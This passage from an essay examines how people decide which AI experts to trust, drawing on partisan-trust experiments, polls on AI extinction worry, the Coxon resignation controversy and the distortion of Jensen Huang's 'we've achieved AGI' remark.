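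### Advice about shapes from political allies

Participants in Kahan's experiment could judge the experts only by their credentials and a quotation. Goldman hoped people would do better if they could see who turned out to be right. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) gave people that chance in *Epistemic spillovers*, using a task unrelated to politics.

American participants looked at coloured shapes and guessed whether each was a "blap". No rule connected the shapes to the answers, so participants were right about half the time. After each guess they saw another person's answer and learned who had been correct. Between shapes, they and the other person gave their opinions on political statements, such as whether a lower voting age would interest young people in politics.

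The other people were really four computer programs, shown as pictures of animals. Two were right about 80% of the shapes, and two were right about half. Within each pair, one agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and the other agreed on 20%.

Participants then judged 120 new shapes. For each, they could choose which of two sources' answers to see, and they expected a larger bonus for doing well. If they had no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 97 and 101 people.

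| Source | Chosen (first run) | Chosen (second run) | Rated competence at shapes (first run) | Rated competence at shapes (second run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares my politics, 80% accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Shares my politics, 50% accurate | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Opposes my politics, 80% accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Opposes my politics, 50% accurate | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

People preferred accurate sources, but they also preferred political allies. In both runs, they rated an ally who was guessing as more competent than an opponent who was usually right. In the first run, they also chose the guessing ally significantly more often than the accurate opponent. In the second run, that difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

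Participants had enough evidence to avoid the mistake, because they had seen each source judge 20 shapes before rating it. Someone who kept count and saw a source get 16 right would have had evidence favoring 80% accuracy over guessing by about 47 to 1. A source's similarity to the participants was also no reason to trust it, because the participants themselves were right only half the time.

Allies also influenced participants more than their accuracy justified. In the first run, when a source disagreed with participants about a shape, they switched to its answer 57% of the time if it was the guessing ally and 58% if it was the accurate opponent. Marks and colleagues found that false beliefs about competence explained part of the preference for allies, so loyalty wasn't the only reason for it. Many participants seem to have believed they were choosing the better adviser.

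The researchers dropped recruits who couldn't reliably tell which sources shared their politics, 37% of all recruits in the first run and 46% in the second. The results therefore describe people who could tell, as members of a partisan community usually can.

An earlier experiment that Marks and colleagues describe is closer to AI forecasting. Participants judged financial assets and watched someone else do the same. They gave that person plenty of credit for correct judgments they had agreed with, but barely any for those they had disagreed with. If people score AI forecasters this way, a sceptic will remember the 2050 forecaster's successes and treat the 2030 forecaster's as luck. Even a published list of checkable predictions would then be less useful than Goldman hoped.

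### What people infer from agreement

When nearly all experts agree, people may conclude that the experts have found the truth or are all biased in the same direction. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked which conclusion Americans draw about climate scientists. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,545 people, including a control group of 847 who received no extra information about the scientists.

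The researchers asked participants to imagine that 50% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change, then 75%, 90%, 97% and 99%. At each level participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much they believed the claim and how skilled and how biased they thought the scientists on each side were. Skill meant the ability to find the truth, and bias meant a tendency to take a position regardless of the evidence.

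In the control group, each 10-point rise in agreement among scientists raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points on average. It also raised both the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed, by 1.5 points, and their perceived bias, by 1.1. These changes were broadly similar for Democrats and Republicans, though the two parties started with very different opinions of the scientists.

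About 45% of the effect of agreement on belief in climate change came from changes in people's opinions of the scientists, mostly of their skill. The share was 40% and 9% in two further samples, so the size of this indirect effect is uncertain. In the sample with the 9% share, agreement had little influence on any opinion of the scientists except skill.

A quarter of the control group became less convinced on average as agreement rose. When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% became less convinced. Perhaps near-unanimity looked suspicious, but some of this is probably noise, since 42% also became less convinced when agreement rose from 50% to 75%.

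Reading a paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief by a further 2.4 points, whatever the level of agreement. A paragraph about the institutions that guard against bias had no clear effect.

People can interpret agreement inside AI companies in the same two ways. If nearly everyone who builds these systems expects rapid progress, an enthusiast can infer that the builders know something outsiders don't, and a sceptic can infer that the companies hire people who already believe this. Orchinik and colleagues also found that people thought dissenters were more skilled, but also more biased, when there were fewer of them. People may therefore see a lone doubter in a confident industry as either an unusually clear thinker or a crank.

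### Why an unexpected ally is prized

A doubt about AI attracts more attention when it comes from inside an AI company than from a known critic, and Bayes' rule gives a good reason for this.

Suppose an insider voices a doubt half the time when it is justified, because speaking up could harm her career, and only 5% of the time when it isn't. She is then 10 times as likely to voice it if it is justified (0.5 ÷ 0.05). A constant critic voices the doubt 95% of the time when it is justified and 90% of the time when it isn't, so he is only 1.06 times as likely to voice it if it is justified. If you started out thinking the doubt was as likely as not to be justified, hearing it from the insider should make you 91% sure that it is, while hearing it from the critic should make you 51% sure. The critic may well be right, but his complaint is very weak evidence that he is.

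Under the same assumptions, the critic is more informative when he doesn't criticize. He refrains 5% of the time if the doubt is justified and 10% of the time if it isn't, so the absence of criticism is 2 to 1 evidence that the doubt is unjustified.

Experiments suggest that people find speakers more persuasive when they argue against their own interest or their party's position. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams reported in 1966 that students were unmoved by a convicted criminal who argued for more lenient courts, but found him about as persuasive as a respected public official when he argued for stricter ones. The political scientist Adam Berinsky studied the false rumour that Barack Obama's healthcare reform would create "death panels" to decide who received treatment. He found that a denial from a Republican, whose party opposed the reform, could lead people of either party to reject the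 rumour. The speakers' meaning was clear in both cases, so neither experiment tested whether people read a mixed remark as stronger than it is because it comes from the other side.

Laypeople who doubt AI would have a reason to treat an insider's mixed remark as support. Suppose an insider who doesn't voice the doubt outright says something like "This is astonishing, and it still has a long way to go" 30% of the time if the doubt is justified and 20% of the time if it isn't. Hearing the remark should then make laypeople somewhat more confident in the doubt.

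| What you hear | Chance if the doubt is justified | Chance if it isn't | Strength of the evidence | Your belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant critic voices the doubt | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| An insider makes a mixed remark | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| An insider voices the doubt | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

A community has little to gain by exaggerating what a critic said, but if it reads the insider's mixed remark as plain doubt, its case appears to improve from 60% to 91%. It therefore has the strongest incentive to read endorsement into the words of speakers whose endorsement would help its case most.

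This may help explain why sceptics and headline writers gave so much weight to the mixed remarks by Karpathy and Sutskever. Two headlines about Karpathy's interview called him an OpenAI cofounder, though he no longer worked there.

An insider's doubt is also weaker evidence when the insider benefits from expressing it. Sutskever's new company was betting on research over scaling, so he had some reason to express doubts about scaling whether or not they were justified. If that raised the chance that he would voice an unjustified doubt from 5% to 25%, the strength of the evidence would fall from 10:1 to 2:1. A reader who thinks of him only as OpenAI's former chief scientist will overestimate how surprising his doubt was.

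Even a sincere insider can mislead if she is the only one people hear about. Suppose ten insiders know the facts and form their opinions separately, and only one voices a doubt. If the doubt were justified, we would expect about five to voice it. Using the same probabilities, this outcome is 32 times as likely if the doubt is unjustified as if it is justified. A community that circulates the one interview and ignores the other nine people will draw the opposite conclusion.

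That calculation assumes insiders feel fairly free to speak, and they may not. Goldman's figures on cancer drugs show roughly how much funding can suppress criticism. If the nonprofit analyses were right to be unfavourable 38% of the time, and the company-funded ones covered similar drugs, the company-funded analysts reported at most 13% of the bad news they should have (5 ÷ 38). Suppose AI insiders voice justified doubts 13% of the time and unjustified ones 1.3% of the time. One insider's statement still favours the doubt by 10 to 1, but her nine colleagues' silence now counts much less against it, so all ten together favour the doubt by about 3 to 1. Outsiders would need to know what happens to employees who speak up to judge how seriously to take a lone dissenter.

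## Whom do people trust on AI, and does it follow party lines?

In early 2025, Americans' opinions of AI scientists had little to do with their politics. By September 2026, liberals had become much more worried than conservatives that AI would end humanity. The change matters because much of the evidence on how people choose experts comes from subjects like climate change and gun control, which had divided Americans for years. Kahan and colleagues found that people accept a scientist as an expert if his conclusion suits their worldview, but the people they studied already knew which conclusion suited them.

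### Competent but not trusted

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Participants rated their agreement with 13 statements about each group on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements covered credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to the public. Each survey used a nationally representative panel of 1,500 to 1,750 adults.

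| Average rating (higher is more favourable) | AI scientists, February 2025 | Scientists in general, February 2025 | Climate scientists, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all statements | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

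People thought AI scientists were nearly as competent as other scientists but trusted them much less. Walter and colleagues put most weight on unintended consequences, where AI scientists got their lowest score, but the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly larger on trustworthiness. So an AI researcher who answers critics by listing her qualifications is defending her competence, which people are least likely to doubt.

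Liberals rated all three groups higher than conservatives did, but ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists and only 2% for AI scientists. Adding news habits raised those figures to 49% and 7%. Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

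The label "AI scientists" may hide a partisan divide, because it covers both researchers who warn of extinction and researchers who call the warning nonsense. If liberals rated worried researchers 4 and unworried ones 2, and conservatives did the reverse, both groups would give AI scientists an average of 3, and the survey would show no divide. Kahan's experimental design would detect such a divide because his team varied what each scientist concluded. Nobody appears to have published a version of the experiment with AI researchers.

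A second survey also found little partisan difference. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, questioned 2,519 American adults online between 7 and 16 October 2025. Asked how risky AI would be for society, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the two highest answers. Age made more difference than party: 57% of people aged 18 to 25 chose those answers, compared with 44% of people aged 65 and over. In their summary, they report that 84% of Republicans expected AI to be at least somewhat beneficial, ten points more than Democrats. But their detailed results add up to about 76% for both parties, so the 84% looks like an error.

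Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to support federal funding for AI research (54% to 45%), but only 4 points more likely to support industry funding. The parties' long-standing disagreement over government spending probably explains much of the larger gap. Eom and colleagues also report partisan differences in how much people trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A university researcher who comments on AI may therefore face some partisan distrust for being a scientist, even if her listeners' views on AI don't follow party lines.

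### Worry since 2023

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put the figures at 61% and 44% in September 2026. Even if each poll had included only 200 liberals, chance would almost never produce a 19-point rise. The one-point fall among conservatives could easily be noise.

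Those two dates don't show when the gap opened, but a YouGov poll from March 2026 suggests that it existed before the uproar over AI that September. The poll found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The figures aren't directly comparable, because party isn't the same as ideology and "a technology" includes nuclear weapons.

| Survey | What people said | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
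|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI will be very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| The poll Labow reported, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |

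Some of these questions are themselves ambiguous. In 2023 YouGov asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Someone might be very concerned because she thinks this is likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely. In an earlier YouGov poll, people ranked threats to humanity somewhat differently by concern than by likelihood. Since 2023, liberals may have come to think extinction is more likely, or they may only have come to see it as a serious subject.

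Worry about the speed of AI is more widely shared. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October that 64% of Americans chose "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Neither party makes up 64% of the country, so this view can't be confined to one party. The poll that Labow reported a month earlier found that a majority of Republicans agreed. But people can think AI is developing too fast because they fear for their jobs or electricity bills, so agreement about speed can coexist with a growing divide over extinction.

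The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is well above YouGov's figure for liberals, and further above its figure for conservatives. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because it is easier to agree that something could potentially threaten survival than that it will cause the end of the human race.

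Before September, few voters treated AI as an important issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Many of those worried about extinction evidently did not worry about it the way partisans worry about abortion or guns.

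Politicians have since given voters more cues. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, reported in mid-September that President Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. Later that month, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, described an effort by his allies to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism". On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. If voters follow these leaders, the gap will probably widen, but populist Republicans who distrust the AI companies are moving their own voters in the opposite direction.

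All these polls asked about AI itself, so they don't show whether liberals and conservatives now trust different experts. Quinnipiac's also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may therefore be ready to believe a researcher who quits such a company in protest.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that the announcement received 169 million views within five days.

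Coxon's argument was narrower than many summaries of it. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, not fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners in future.

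Coxon's supporters stressed that he was an insider and that other insiders agreed with him. The most prominent of these insiders was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI do what people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, described Hubinger as Coxon's "boss", but Coxon worked on pretraining and Hubinger led a different team. Hubinger's estimate also changed as people repeated it. For example, paddo gave it as over 10% "this decade", which many readers would take to mean by 2030, but ten years from Hubinger's post is 2036.

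Coxon's critics mostly attacked his motives. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". Citing unnamed sources, the media outlet Pirate Wires alleged that a public relations firm with clients in AI safety had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was working with no outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026) shared the allegation on the conservative forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. If true, it would bear on Coxon's honesty, which matters for the parts of his account that nobody else can check, but not on whether AI is dangerous.

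Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, called Coxon "the real thing technically" in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), mentioning a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But he argued that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement, and shared its fears about AI, before he worked on large models. Goertzel's evidence was indirect, and included a fellowship at a London college that had reportedly received effective altruist money and a scholarship whose exact value he called gossip.

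If Goertzel is right, Coxon's warning is weaker evidence about what goes on inside the companies. Someone who expected catastrophe before he joined would probably warn about it whatever he saw there, so he would be closer to a constant critic than a reluctant insider. But his earlier beliefs don't make him a worse witness to what his colleagues told him.

Both sides also argued about Coxon's money. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. A writer at Fortune (2026) thought this protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who taught at Berkeley for many years, said that young people who resign like this "claim to be giving up money" but already have their stock options. Both were partly right, because Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but kept his OpenAI ones.

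Coxon's OpenAI shares could bias him either way. If his warning leads to strict regulation, they will probably lose value, so he was speaking against his own interest. If talk of extinction makes investors think AI must be enormously powerful, he might gain. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that many people saw Hubinger's post, weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing, as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Readers who already believe in fear marketing will count the shares against Coxon, and others will count them in his favour.

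### What Coxon could testify to

Gary Marcus disagreed with Coxon about extinction but judged him more carefully than most of his supporters did. In Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he first rejected several attacks on Coxon as false or unsupported, including the claims that he had been an entry-level employee and was a Democratic operative. He then argued that Coxon was in a position to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, but that much of the rest was speculation outside his expertise. Applied to Coxon's main claims, the distinction gives roughly these results:

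| Claim | How well placed was Coxon to know? |
|---|---|
| People at the companies believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. | Well placed, after three years working among them. The colleagues who confided in him may have been gloomier than the rest. |
| The companies' safety work can't withstand the pressure to race. | Partly. He saw the pressure at two companies, but he was predicting that Anthropic would cut corners, not reporting that it had. |
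| AI could in fact kill everyone by the end of the decade. | No better than many other researchers. Training models teaches little about how an AI would defeat governments and armies. |

Hubinger's post supports the first claim, although people who work on AI safety are probably more worried than their colleagues. Marcus expected such beliefs to be common but not universal at the companies.

Marcus wasn't neutral either. He had long accused the companies of recklessness, and he accepted the part of Coxon's account that supported this. By his own test, his confidence that AI won't exterminate humanity also requires more than knowledge of AI. But his distinction is useful to people who disagree with him, because it depends on how Coxon came to know each thing rather than on whether they like the conclusion.

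At least one reader then took Marcus to be endorsing more than he had. In his first reaction, *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) said Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but called his post a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective" on dangerous thinking at the companies. Marcus was calling the description of the companies plausible, not the warning of extinction. The next day, Josh Marshall quoted Marcus's reaction in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* and took it to mean that the warning was too alarmist about timing but "not implausible and not something to laugh off".

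Marshall may have read quickly, since he also credited the mathematician Terence Tao's warnings to Matteo Wong, a journalist who had interviewed Tao. His reading also didn't clearly favour one side. He was sceptical of insiders' probability estimates, yet he was trying to persuade fellow critics of AI to take the warning seriously. He had noticed "mostly left-leaning AI critics" reflexively dismissing it as another attempt by the companies to scare people. If that impression is right, politically engaged people on the left reacted differently from the growing number of liberals who told YouGov they were worried. Opponents of the AI companies had reason to reject the warning because it came from inside the industry, but also to welcome it because it accused the industry of recklessness.

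### An eminent ally for every camp

Jordan went further than Marcus and dismissed both Coxon's fears and the AI company circles he came from. In an interview for the French newspaper Libération (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*), Cerf (2026) asked him whether Coxon's concern was common among young researchers. Jordan said it was, among young people at the AI companies, many of whom, he said, weren't really engineers and came from the humanities. That description fits Coxon poorly, a mathematician who trained models for a living, though it may be true of some of the others. Goertzel, who liked Coxon's politics no better than Jordan did, said he would probably hire Coxon to train models if he weren't a "doomer".

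Cerf then asked about Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Jordan objected that Hinton had never created a company offering real services to real people, but that has no bearing on whether a superintelligence is possible. According to Jordan, Hinton reasons that scientists understand how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then make many copies and combine what they learn. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan said. A layperson can't easily judge whether he is right, but can see that his second objection addresses Hinton's argument.

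Hinton has a Nobel Prize, and the journal Science once described Jordan as the most influential computer scientist. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon resigned, shares Hinton's worry. Axios quoted him as expecting humanity to permanently lose control of a superintelligence built "without more robust alignment".

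A member of any camp can therefore defer to a leading expert without changing their mind, and can honestly call this trusting the science. Someone who rejects the main conclusion on climate change has to explain away nearly the whole field, but on extinction from AI they only have to explain away some of its most famous members. Each side already has reasons to dismiss the other's experts, since LeCun runs an AI company and Jordan thinks Hinton has wandered into science fiction.

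A camp without a suitable expert may still find a quotation that seems to support its position. According to paddo, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but also set out a plan for Anthropic to keep developing AI. People who want the companies to stop can quote his statement as an admission from the head of one of them. People who want Anthropic to continue can reply that he knows the dangers as well as Coxon does and still thinks developing AI is right. It is unclear from the statement which of Coxon's claims Amodei accepts, and the three in the table above would commit him to very different things.

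## What happens to a statement as an online community passes it on?

Most people who quote an AI expert never heard her full remarks. They saw a clip, a headline or a post about the clip, and whoever made each version decided what to leave out. Her definitions, her doubts and the question she was answering can all be lost, even if nobody means to mislead.

A March 2026 interview with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is a good example because anyone can compare the transcript with several later versions.

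### From an interview to a comment thread

Huang talked with the podcaster Lex Fridman for more than two hours. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman recalled Huang's point that any date for AGI depends on the definition. Fridman then proposed a definition he called "ridiculous", an AI that could "essentially do your job", meaning start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asked Huang whether that was 5, 10, 15 or 20 years away.

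"I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

Six seconds later Huang began to explain. He pointed out that Fridman had said a billion, but "you didn't say forever". He imagined an AI agent making a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents before it went out of business. Less than two minutes after his original answer, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". So he thought an AI might get lucky with a billion-dollar fad, but he didn't think it could build a company like his, though Fridman had begun by asking about Huang's job.

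If a clip ends at "achieved AGI", viewers hear neither qualification. If it runs for another minute, they hear about the fad but not the "zero percent". A clip that starts at Huang's answer also leaves out the definition.

The headline of Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, left out "I think" and Fridman's test, although its second half warned that nobody agrees on what AGI means. The caption under Huang's photograph put "AGI has already been achieved" in quotation marks, but Huang did not use those words in his answer to Fridman. The headline of Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* kept "I think", but the introduction described an AI that could run "an entire multi-trillion-dollar company". Nvidia was worth about four trillion dollars, roughly 4,000 times Fridman's threshold, and Huang had put the odds of that case at zero. The change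 is partly excusable because Fridman did say "do your job".

Even the transcript may contain an error where it has Huang and Fridman discussing "Open-Claude". Huang probably meant OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Tom's Guide reports he had recently praised. A reader could easily think he was recommending Anthropic's Claude.

On the discussion site Tildes, moocow1452 started a thread about the interview, now titled *Nvidia CEO declares AI could start, grow, and run a successful technology company*. The thread's web address contains "we've achieved AGI", so someone probably changed the title later to include Fridman's test. The new title was better, but it still left out how briefly the company might last.

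| Version | What a reader gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A clip that stops at "achieved AGI" | Fridman's test and Huang's answer | Both of Huang's qualifications |
| Kahn's headline | "We've achieved AGI", and a warning that people dispute the term | "I think", the test and both qualifications |
| Tom's Guide's introduction | An AI that could do Huang's job | The billion-dollar threshold and the "zero percent" |
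| The title on Tildes | Fridman's test | Both qualifications |

The comments lost some of this context and recovered some of it. One person who hadn't really watched the interview called the claim extraordinary and asked for extraordinary evidence. When another asked who "we" were, moocow1452 pasted in the exchange but stopped at "achieved AGI". Someone replied that the statement was ridiculous and asked where the billion-dollar companies were, a question Huang's next words would have at least partly answered. Another commenter explained the definition and the limits accurately.

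Most commenters in the thread treated Huang as a salesman, but one saw him as an ally. That commenter read the remark as a "quiet confession" that anyone can succeed with enough seed funding, though Huang had not mentioned funding.

By September, a Fortune (2026) article about the stock market described the remark simply as an occasion when Huang "declared AGI". The writer had good reason to remember it that way, because Huang had just announced on X that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had reached AGI.

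### What shortening does without any partisans

A message can change like this even when nobody takes sides. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) describes an experiment modelled on the game of telephone. The researchers paid online workers to shorten 16 summaries of medical studies, each about 2,000 characters long. One worker cut the text to 1,000 characters, another cut that version to 500, and so on down to 64, about the length of a headline. For comparison, other workers shortened the original directly to each length.

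Accuracy fell most for the main conclusion. Summaries produced by the chains stated it correctly about 25 percentage points less often than summaries of the same length by workers who had read the original. In one chain, the final version contradicted the source, which reported that coffee drinkers were more likely to die but that the link reversed once the researchers allowed for smoking.

Among people who worked from the original, those who did well on a quiz about the subject lost fewer facts. Further down the chain, knowledge of the subject made no significant difference to how many facts survived, perhaps because people couldn't restore what someone else had already removed. The same could happen on a forum full of programmers if they all start from the same headline.

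A good early summary helped, though. Versions that descended from the best summary at each stage preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as direct summaries did, but they preserved the conclusion less well. Summaries that kept more of the source's key phrases also held up better in later steps.

The workers had no stake in coffee, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. People on social media can copy an expert's exact words, which should prevent some errors but not all. In Huang's case, "we've achieved AGI" is an accurate quotation, and the problem came from its context.

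### Judging a post by its title

The shorter versions matter because many people never open the longer ones. S. Shyam Sundar and his colleagues studied more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 for a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, people shared about 75% of news links without opening them, which came to some 80 billion shares. Penn State, where Sundar works, reported that people did this more often with left-wing and right-wing links than with politically neutral ones. Some of them may have read the article elsewhere, but few would have seen a qualification that appeared only in its sixth paragraph.

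Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded the activity of 309 Reddit users for a year through a browser extension. The users voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first opening the content or the comments. Reddit uses votes to rank posts, and the users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. So people who had read only a title helped decide which titles others would see. Because the users volunteered, they may not be typical, and the extension missed anything they read while logged out.

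If the title is most of what people judge, its wording matters a lot. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. People shared posts about the opposing party about twice as often as posts about the poster's own party. Each additional word for the opposing side, such as the name of one of its politicians, raised the odds of a share by 67%. Negative and moral language had a much weaker relationship with sharing.

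Words for one's own side had a much weaker link to sharing. On Twitter, each such word in a post by a member of Congress was associated with 15% to 25% fewer retweets. If AI camps behave like American parties, a sceptic would get more shares by posting "Even the AI boosters admit it doesn't work" than "Another expert agrees with us", whatever the expert meant.

Nobody has tested that on AI camps. These figures are also correlations, and politicians may attack their opponents over the issues people already care about most. To get closer to the cause, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) examined 43,932 headlines in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* and concluded that the effects of negative language and group labels add together.

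The thread about Huang fits the pattern. The comment with the most votes (40) was about his financial motive for exaggerating, while the comment that explained Fridman's definition and the limits Huang put on his claim got 5. Early comments tend to collect more votes, so the difference is only suggestive.

### How far a clarification travels

No study appears to have measured how many people see an expert's clarification compared with the original remark. The nearest evidence is discouraging. Rathje and colleagues cite research which found that false rumours spread farther and faster on Twitter than true ones, especially about politics. But a clarification by a famous researcher is itself news, so it may spread farther than an ordinary correction.

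A clarification can reach as many people as the original clip and still miss most of those who saw the clip. Suppose a million people see the clip and a million see the clarification, but only 200,000 see both. Then 800,000 people have seen only the clip. This could easily happen if the clip spreads among sceptics while the clarification spreads mostly among the expert's followers.

Ordinary users may do more to close that gap than official fact-checkers. *Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) describes a study of COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter in which ordinary users posted 96% of the corrections. Their corrections also drew more attention than those from professionals. The commenters who posted Huang's transcript made a similar correction, but it reached only people who opened the thread.

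Correcting people also seems to do little to change what they post next. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable fall in misleading posts from accounts after other users had corrected them. Better corrections were no more effective than worse ones, and the accounts with the most misleading records became more active after their first correction.

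Fact-checkers may not step in at all when the misreading comes from a clipped but accurate quotation.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

Even when a clarification reaches a community, its effect depends on what the community thinks of the person who made it. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes between these two kinds of community, which people often confuse.

An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices. It can form by accident, for example when people get their news from friends who share their interests. Its members have no particular reason to distrust an outsider, so Nguyen thinks exposure to the missing information can burst the bubble.

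People in an echo chamber may be exposed to every point of view, but their shared beliefs include reasons to distrust outsiders, so they discount what an outsider tells them before hearing it. Exposure to outside views then achieves nothing or makes matters worse.

Members of a bubble and members of an echo chamber are likely to respond differently to a clarification such as those that Karpathy and Sutskever posted. In a bubble, members keep the wrong impression because they haven't seen the clarification, and most will correct it when somebody shows them. Those who remember the ambiguous remark as a clear one will need more persuading. In an echo chamber, members see the clarification and explain it away, perhaps by supposing that the speaker's investors made him write it.

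If members believe that an expert who shares their view would be pressed into posting a clarification 90% of the time, and that an expert they had misread would also post one 90% of the time, then by Bayes' rule the clarification gives them no reason to change their minds. They may even become more confident in their leaders if a popular member predicted that the expert would "walk it back within a week", because the clarification makes that member look perceptive. Nguyen credits the analysis of this mechanism to the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it "evidential preemption".

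Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about child trafficking in a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer went there with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Users of the forum where the theory had spread decided he was a paid actor.

A community that explains away an expert's clarification is in the odd position of trusting his original statement but not his explanation of it. This can be reasonable when the original statement expressed a doubt that went against his interests and the clarification served them, because the doubt then deserves more weight. Speakers do sometimes retreat under pressure, and Nguyen points out that distrusting nearly everyone can be right, as it was for opponents of the Nazis in 1930s Germany.

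A better test is how the community would have interpreted silence. If members would have taken silence as proof that he stood by the remark, and they take a clarification as proof that he was pressured, then nothing he could have done would have counted as evidence against their reading.

Nobody seems to have established which AI communities are bubbles and which are echo chambers. Nguyen notes that counting the sources members read can reveal only a bubble, so researchers would have to measure whom members trust, and why.

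### How hostile the setting is

Some online communities exist mainly to argue about AI, and their members are often hostile to each other. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts made in 25 Reddit communities between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. Four of the communities were general AI forums, such as r/ChatGPT. Of the other 21, which were devoted to the dispute over AI, 15 opposed it, four supported it and two hosted debate.

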